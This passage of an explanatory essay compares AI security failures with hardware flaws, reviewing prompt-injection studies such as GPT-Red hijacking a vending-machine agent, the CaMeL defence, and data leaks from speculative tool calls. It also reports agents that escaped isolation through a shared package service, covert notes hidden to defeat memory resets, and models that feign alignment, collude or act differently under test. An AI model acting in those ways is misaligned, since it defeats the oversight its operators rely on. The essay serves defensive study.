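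1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%.

Anthropic's own figures for the same model show a similar rise in a different test, which used coding tasks and an automated attacker. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

### Red-teaming by models

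In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. GPT-Red and a group of defending models learn together. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and finish their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model of that name succeeded in 84% of scenarios taken from a public competition, compared with 13% for people. The comparison differs in two ways from the one made the year before, whose result it seems to reverse. Nasr and colleagues counted whether anybody in a crowd eventually succeeded, and GPT-Red could test drafts on its target before submitting one. The paper also reports that the ordinary model GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it couldn't test drafts and much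 better when it could. GPT-Red did better still, so its special training also helped.

GPT-Red's attacks have also worked outside simulations. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product and sell it at that price, and cancel another customer's order.

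Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. GPT-Red can then attack each new model without another competition.

GPT-Red's coverage is harder to judge. For attacks through outside data, it may alter one tool's response or a limited set of files, so this set-up excludes failures that need text from two separate sources. GPT-Red did find a type of attack that was new to OpenAI, in which the attacker's text imitates the target model's reasoning, although other researchers found it at about the same time. The attack was a new way to cause prompt injection, a failure people had known about since 2022. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

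OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind that a user types. On types of attack and task that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. These results are probably a better guide than the 0.05% figure to how it would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

#### Stronger attackers and more attempts

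In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether prompt injection was nearly solved. Fewer than 1% of the attacks that people wrote for a public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those attacks are older than the models, and an attacker who writes new ones may do better.

Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote 100 scenarios and used 16 agents that shared notes and built on one another's best attempts, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. They then counted how many scenarios each target survived.

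| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon withstood the weaker attacker in every scenario, but it failed in a third of them against a stronger attacker with about twice as many attempts. When the attacking agents could add each success to a shared list of strategies, the share of scenarios that Gemini 3.8 Flash survived fell from about 35% to 5%. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the protections that Google places around its models, so a finished product should resist more of these attacks.

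Smaller adaptive tests have also found failures that a fixed test missed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave an attacking model a small number of attempts and told it only whether each had worked. PIGuard, which had blocked every attack in a fixed test with GPT-4o mini, let through 28%. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user had not specified what the agent should do, for example by telling it to follow whatever instructions were in a document. People often delegate work in this way, so a test with precise instructions can make an agent look safer than it is.

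### Deciding what counts as a failure

All these automated attackers need an oracle to decide whether an attempt has succeeded. Success is easiest to check when the attacker wants one exact action. In a scenario from Kurakin and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record somebody's blood pressure instead. The attempt succeeds only if the agent calls the tool the attacker intended, with the intended numbers and nearly the intended text. A program can check this without interpreting what the agent writes.

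Kurakin and colleagues made the target action in these scenarios random and usually harmless, because a model that refuses a harmful action may have recognised the harm without recognising that the instruction came from an outsider. As a result, the score does not measure how much damage an attacker could do. They answer that attackers can build a harmful result from harmless steps, which is true, but their test does not measure how often that would work.

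Jailbreaks are harder to score because a harmful answer has no exact definition. Testers usually use another model to judge the answers, and the attacker can then learn to get high scores without producing a harmful answer. Nasr and colleagues saw one automated attacker get high scores by repeating a piece of text many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. They checked every reported success by hand. Even the automatic checks in their competition were sometimes wrong, so human judges decided the appeals.

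Wallace and colleagues give the judge a detailed scoring guide and reject some attacks before scoring them. For example, an attack doesn't count if it already contains the forbidden information and only asks for a translation. They still report wrong labels and ambiguous cases. When they replayed a set of human attacks on GPT-5.6, the only recorded success was a grading mistake. At low failure rates, grading mistakes can outnumber real failures.

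Comparing two sets of results can reveal a leak without anyone having to judge an answer. Hardware fuzzers compare two runs of a program, and Gu and colleagues compared two sets of response times. Both methods work only if someone already suspects a particular leak and knows what the results should look like without it.

Nobody had such an expectation for emergent misalignment. Betley noticed it because an answer surprised him, and the researchers then chose questions to measure it. The choice of questions matters a good deal, as the difference between 20% and 5.9% shows. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect is broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict a retrained model's score on a question from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. If that finding holds up, testers could use such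 predictions to pick the questions most likely to reveal a problem, but they would still need to decide which answers are bad.

### CaMeL and the flow of data

Analyzing a design can reveal a flaw without any attack on a running system. In 2023 Willison proposed an assistant with two language models. One takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives outside text. The other, which has no tools, processes that text. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere traced the data through this design and found a gap, which Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

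Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document that he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The first model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. The second model reads the notes to find the address. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the second model may return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

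The researchers' own system, CaMeL, closes this gap in three steps:

1. The first model turns the user's request into a short program, before the system reads any outside text.
2. The second model extracts what the program needs, such as Bob's address, and still has no tools.
3. An ordinary piece of software runs the program. It labels every value with its origin and with who may read it, and checks these labels against a set of rules before each use of a tool.

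In this example, the label shows that the address came from the notes. If a rule allows the assistant to send documents only to addresses the user already trusts, the software stops and asks the user about any other address. This method is information-flow control, which Myers's team had applied to processors.

CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add a step to the program, and that data cannot go where the rules forbid. Both guarantees hold even if the attacker's text completely misleads the second model. But they depend on correct rules, which users have to write and maintain. Users who get too many approval requests may also start approving all of them. Narisetty and colleagues mention two more weaknesses. The system trusts whatever the user types, including text the user was tricked into pasting. CaMeL's developers also showed that it has side channels of its own, because the steps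 a program takes can depend on private data and so reveal something about it.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, no attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. The same model completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls this comparable performance, which is fair for these tasks, although CaMeL also needed almost three times as many tokens.

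CaMeL works much less well on other tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after starting. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and that include helpful outside instructions, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on these tasks because it fixes its plan before it reads anything, which blocks helpful instructions as well as an attacker's.

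#### Do the guarantees survive adaptive attackers?

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested CaMeL and similar systems mostly against fixed attacks, as was the case for the 12 defences that later failed. They ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks each use of a tool against written rules. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one handwritten attack, so it is weak evidence on its own. But Ma and colleagues also found that Progent withstood their adaptive attacks when several other defences did not.

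*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine differently protected systems against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Code can do this well when it is given the exact secret to look for, but it would be much less useful against a misleading summary or harmful advice.

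Enforcing a rule outside the model therefore seems more reliable than training the model to resist, at least where engineers can state the rule exactly. But Progent also became much less useful on Li and colleagues' tasks, because accurate rules are hard to write for a large set of tools.

### What only deployment revealed

On September 15, 2022, three days after Willison named prompt injection, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Members of the public soon made it reveal its instructions and post a threat against the US president. Cefalu had already shown OpenAI the weakness, but these attacks also showed that companies were putting GPT-3 in front of strangers without protection and that strangers would attack it for fun.

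People still test newly released AI systems this way. Schmidt Sciences, which funds research on trustworthy AI, reports that within hours of the 2025 release of OpenAI's web-browsing assistant Atlas, researchers deceived it by hiding text in ordinary web pages.

Deployment also exposes combinations that no single company tests. Fahey sent requests through the live services and detected the prompt caches shared through the OpenRouter gateway. In Paul and Nandy's collection, the company with mismatched search models learned of the problem when a user complained.

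Incident reports, however, depend on somebody noticing the failure. A hijacked bot is easy to notice, but users see nothing unusual when a shared cache leaks their prompt or their assistant quietly sends out a file. Researchers, not victims, reported both the cache leaks and EchoLeak.

Several reports of one incident may also come from the same source. The AI Incident Database lists four reports for the Twitter bot, and one of them, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), is a copy of Willison's post.

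### What stays out of the record

Judging by the published cases, outsiders discover most AI failures, but this may be partly because they have more reason to publish. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can repair it without telling anyone, and there is no public count of such repairs.

OpenAI had been using earlier versions of GPT-Red to find and repair weaknesses for about six months before it described the work. It keeps the model private so that criminals cannot use it. Preamble's report of prompt injection might have stayed private for longer if Goodside had not also found the flaw.

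Researchers also withhold their strongest attacks, for the same understandable reason. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 successful attacks from their competition, but all were against the open model Qwen and none worked on a closed model. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker with public code, Meta's Prompt Siren. It succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model with its usual protections, while their own attacker succeeded in 6. An outsider who tests a new model with public tools will therefore tend to overestimate how safe it is.

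Some failures have gone unreported because nobody recognised them. Betley wonders whether other researchers have come just as close to a surprising result and missed it.

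## How far does the comparison with hardware hold?

Simha Sethumadhavan, a computer scientist at Columbia University, compared AI agents with processors in an essay for Computer Architecture Today, the blog of the professional group SIGARCH (June 2026). A processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts work before the outcome is known. An agent predicts what its user wants and starts reading files, running programs and contacting other services. When a prediction is wrong, both go back and try again, and both leave traces of the failed attempt. An attacker can cause wrong predictions in both, by training the processor's branch predictor or by planting text for the agent to read.

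Sethumadhavan separates visible traces, such as junk files, from hidden ones, such as the timing of network requests or a summary of the conversation that the agent has sent to another company's server. Users can tell the agent to clean up the visible traces. People may not think to look for the hidden ones, which are often in systems the user can't inspect. Hidden traces also have more time to spread than they do in a processor, because an agent may follow a wrong guess for seconds or minutes rather than nanoseconds.

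### Agents that guess ahead and go back

Some agents save time by sending requests before they know whether they will need the results. In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent looks up tenancy law, available apartments, eviction law and interest rates on personal loans, but its answer uses only the tenancy law search. The other services have still received requests suggesting that the user may face eviction and need a loan, which the user never said.

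The researchers wrote 30 tasks and asked a language model to work out a sensitive fact about the user from the requests that outside services received. The model succeeded 44% of the time when the agent did not guess ahead and 97% when it did. Limiting the guesses to tools that only read data made no difference, and neither did deleting records afterwards. Rewriting sensitive requests before they left reduced the success rate to 53%, and sending them to an internal substitute reduced it to 42%. Because the researchers wrote the tasks themselves, the results show how the leak works but not how often it matters in practice. The leak is simpler than Spectre because the outsider receives the request itself and doesn't have to infer it from a cache.

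Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause a different kind of failure. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that save an agent's progress so it can return to an earlier point. Suppose an agent removes malware from a software project, scans the project and records that it is clean. If a user then restores the earlier files but keeps the agent's newer records, the agent may release the infected version as verified. The scan and the restoration both worked, so this is an emergent failure in the strict sense.

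A processor avoids this problem by restoring all its registers to the same moment. Agent systems often restore only the conversation or only the files, and none can undo what has already happened in the outside world, such as a payment. In attacks on three popular systems, Wu and colleagues got malware past a check, forwarded email without permission and made a payment twice.

### Whose problem is it?

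Sethumadhavan doubts that companies will deal with the hidden traces, because each can call them somebody else's problem. The model's provider can say that whoever deploys it should contain its side effects. The deploying company can leave the problem to the makers of the software that runs the agent, and they can leave it to the makers of the operating system. Chip manufacturers can say that software should keep sensitive programs apart. The user bears the combined risk and has the least power to inspect or repair anything.

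Similarly, good solutions to Spectre exist, but they are costly or need several companies to cooperate. Manufacturers can point to the lack of large-scale attacks or blame another layer of the system, as AMD did when it attributed the weakness in Safe RET to Linux.

Companies can also pass responsibility to the person supervising the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites the Uber test car that killed a cyclist in 2018. The automated system had failed to recognise the cyclist, but prosecutors charged the safety driver. An AI assistant that asks its user to approve every email may protect the user, but it also lets the supplier blame the user for the assistant's mistakes.

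The argument about incentives is more convincing for products with many suppliers than for those one company controls. OpenAI and Microsoft fixed the Whisper Leak flaw on their own servers within months of hearing about it, but nobody took the same responsibility for the prompt caches that leaked through gateways.

### Lessons from older security problems

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety training of language models with several older problems in computer security. The closest parallel is memory corruption, in which an attacker's data overwrites something that controls a program. It accounts for about 70% of the software vulnerabilities reported each year. Decades of added protections for C and C++ did not end it, whereas languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors from the start. Language models also mix instructions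 with data, so the paper recommends changing the design instead of blocking one attack after another. One such design, CaMeL, locks in an agent's plan before the agent reads outside text.

Another lesson is that defenders lose when attacks take much less effort than defences. According to Williams-King and colleagues, for 22 months one short phrase could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's models. They also warn that security added late leaves gaps. GPT-4o refused to answer a harmless test question about breaking into a car when asked in English or in Japanese, but answered when the request combined the two languages. They suggest that its safety training covered each language but not the combination.

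They predicted that attackers would keep winning until models had more principled defences. This now looks a little too pessimistic, because training against automated attackers has made recent models much harder to hijack, although the most persistent attackers still get through.

The paper's last lesson is that systems whose failure would be catastrophic need formal methods. Such methods are much harder to apply to an agent than to a processor.

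### No written architecture

A processor can cleanly discard work based on a wrong guess because its architecture defines which results are final. Sethumadhavan points out that AI agents have no equivalent definition.

A phone app is easier to check than an agent because its developer writes a fixed program and declares which permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an agent that receives only a sentence of instruction from its user. An agent told to comment on one item in a project needs permission only to write that comment. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent's permissions have to change, perhaps after it has read text from a stranger.

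Failures are harder to discover in AI agents than in hardware. A hardware fuzzer can compare a chip's registers with the results the architecture requires, but a tester has no such reference for most of what an agent does. Researchers could write leakage contracts for processors because a list of instructions already existed. For an agent, even a simple rule against sharing sensitive data requires somebody to define "sensitive". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it an open problem to translate such rules into a form that software can enforce, partly because nobody can fully check the translation.

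But the written architecture also misled people, since chips could satisfy it and still leak data. With an AI agent, it is at least obvious that the specification is missing, and engineers can add a partial one, as CaMeL does. Another system, ceLLMate, checks the web requests a browser agent sends. A mouse click means little by itself, but the request it produces shows what the agent is trying to do.

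### Parts that nobody fully understands

Engineers can explain what a cache does and why. They also understand a language model's training method, arithmetic and surrounding software, but they usually can't explain why its trained weights produce a particular answer. An AI product is therefore built from pieces that engineers understand, except for what the model has learned.

This makes new kinds of failure harder to predict. "Opening Pandora's Box" predicted from published designs what a prefetcher would leak, but the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment knew of no theory that had predicted it.

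Individual failures may be easier to find in AI models than in hardware. Christodorescu and colleagues note that models work with continuous numbers rather than a fixed set of instructions, so attackers can use optimisation to improve an input step by step. Testers can do the same. Outsiders also have experience studying hidden components, as when Jann Horn's team had to work out Intel's secret branch predictor by experiment. With a model, however, they can't look up the design afterwards to check that they have found everything.

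### Answers that vary

The faulty Pentium repeated its mistakes exactly. A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, because services usually choose each token partly at random. In the work on emergent misalignment, one question produced a misaligned answer about 5% of the time. If the replies are independent, a tester needs 59 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

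1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%.

This variation makes failures harder to find and to confirm, but hardware testers have similar problems. Spectre measurements are noisy, for example, and some Rowhammer flips are hard to reproduce. A developer can make a model much more repeatable by having it always choose the most likely token, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an attacker can still change its behaviour by changing the input. This sensitivity to wording is probably a bigger obstacle than randomness, because no tester can try every wording.

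A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams-King and colleagues compare this with malicious software that stays harmless when it detects that it is running on an analyst's simulated computer. A processor can react differently to different programs, but it doesn't detect that it is being evaluated. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence about a capable model than about a chip.

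### Models that last for weeks

Some computer hardware stays in use for decades, and its owners can't easily replace it. An AI company can replace its model for every customer in weeks, which makes failures easier to fix but has a mixed effect on finding them.

Researchers have little time to study any one version of an AI model. The cache-timing research that led to Meltdown built up over about 12 years, on chips whose basic design changed slowly, whereas Carlini and Nasr's timing attack on GPT-3.5 was out of date after a month. A safety result can go out of date just as quickly, so somebody has to repeat the tests for each new model.

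On the other hand, tests are often easy to repeat, and the main weaknesses, such as prompt injection, persist from one model to the next. Models' short lifetimes probably make common failures easier to find, because companies test for them so often, but likely make it harder to find rare failures that take years of study.

### Accidents with no broken part

Engineers in other fields have studied failures caused by how parts combine for much longer than AI researchers have. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, uses the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander as examples. In both, the components met their requirements, but the designers had misunderstood how they would affect the whole system. Engineers who use systems safety, the approach Leveson developed, therefore look for the causes of accidents in how a system controls the interactions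 between its parts, including the people who run it.

Adding a backup or safety device can create new interactions. NASA once tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. Leveson reports that every software problem in the flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, not from the control software itself. Dulac and colleagues describe how a piece of metal added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core. They prefer to remove the hazard or loosen the connections between parts, as air traffic controllers do by dividing the sky into sectors and limiting how aircraft pass between them.

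Kroll and colleagues apply this approach to AI. They argue that a benchmark for bias or alignment tests a component, so a good score can't establish that the product is safe in use. Safety also depends on who deploys the model, the pressure they are under and whether anybody listens to warnings. In most of the disasters they discuss, somebody knew about the danger beforehand. They also call the leaks from speculative execution "foreseeable", which is harder to accept because so many capable researchers missed them.

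#### Finding hazards on paper

Leveson's approach also led to Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in advance. An analyst lists the losses to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls each process. The analyst then asks whether each control action could cause harm by being absent, wrong, badly timed, or too long or too short. Finally, the analyst works out how each harmful case could arise.

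Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied this method to a proposed system in which an AI company uses an untrusted agent for research. The system's software resets the agent's memory so that it can't carry information from one task to the next. The analysis showed that the agent might still do so by hiding notes in files it was allowed to use. This could happen even if the memory reset and the file store both worked correctly.

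About a year later, OpenAI's agents did something similar during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the agents communicated between supposedly isolated runs through a shared service that supplied software packages. Mylius did not predict this incident and started from a threat that other researchers had already described. But without attacking a running system, Mylius found the same general problem, which is that a shared place to write defeats isolation. The method could be especially useful for agents because it doesn't require understanding what happens inside the model.

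### Do safety techniques fail together?

AI companies often rely on several imperfect protections, hoping that one will work when another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) point out that how well this works depends on whether the protections fail under the same conditions. Suppose there are ten protections, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in 10 billion. If the protections always fail together, the chance is one in ten.

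Even a small overlap in what defeats the protections can make total failure much more likely. Suppose one condition defeats all ten protections and has a 1% chance of occurring. The chance of total failure is then at least 1%, which is 100 million times what it would be if the protections failed independently.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning AI with human intentions and seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

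- companies are unwilling to pay for safety;
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude;
- something triggers emergent misalignment;
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- a model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
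| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates them, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers change how the model represents ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the results | 2 | 0 |
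| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not act | 1 | 2 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Using all three may therefore add much less protection than using three techniques with different weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since the only weakness they share is that both fail if a model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in the table, but companies may find them too expensive or too limited to use.

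These counts are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. It is also inconsistent in places. For example, they treat iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion in their summary, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

Experiments on deployed defences raise a similar concern. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an attacker can develop one attack for a model and another for the filter that guards it, then combine the attacks to get past both. Dung and Mai's analysis also leaves out that combining two sound defences can create a new weakness, as it did in Microsoft's Sigries.

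### Is the model the real problem?

A reader could accept all these parallels and still think hardware is a poor guide, because most AI failures today seem to come from weaknesses in the model. Prompt injection is one example, and the harmful downloads in the trials with add-on skills are another. If these cases are typical, the best remedy is a better model.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better models help but argues that they can't be the only protection. Instructions in ordinary language are often ambiguous, so even a well-behaved model may misjudge what its user has authorised. The paper also examines 11 real attacks on agents. Each let information reach somewhere it shouldn't have and broke at least one other established security principle. For example, six of the agents had more access than they needed. These findings don't show which weakness mattered most, but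 they show that engineers had more than one way to prevent each attack.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports both sides. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards, and the agents behaved badly without direction from outside. But the containment also failed, because it blocked direct connections to the internet while letting the package service make connections on the agents' behalf. A better-behaved model or a more carefully connected service might have prevented the attack.

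Another reply, from Kroll and colleagues, is that a large model only looks like a single part. It combines many components, inputs and human decisions, so a failure inside it may also come from how they interact. This description is reasonable, but it makes the comparison with Spectre less exact. Engineers could specify and check the cache and the branch predictor separately, but the pieces inside a trained model have no such specifications, so nobody can say whether each one worked as it should.

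Some failures don't depend on the model being weak. A gateway that mixes its customers' prompt caches leaks their data no matter which model the provider runs. An agent that guesses ahead may reveal more about its user as its guesses improve. If models keep getting better at resisting attacks, failures like these should make up a larger share of those that remain.
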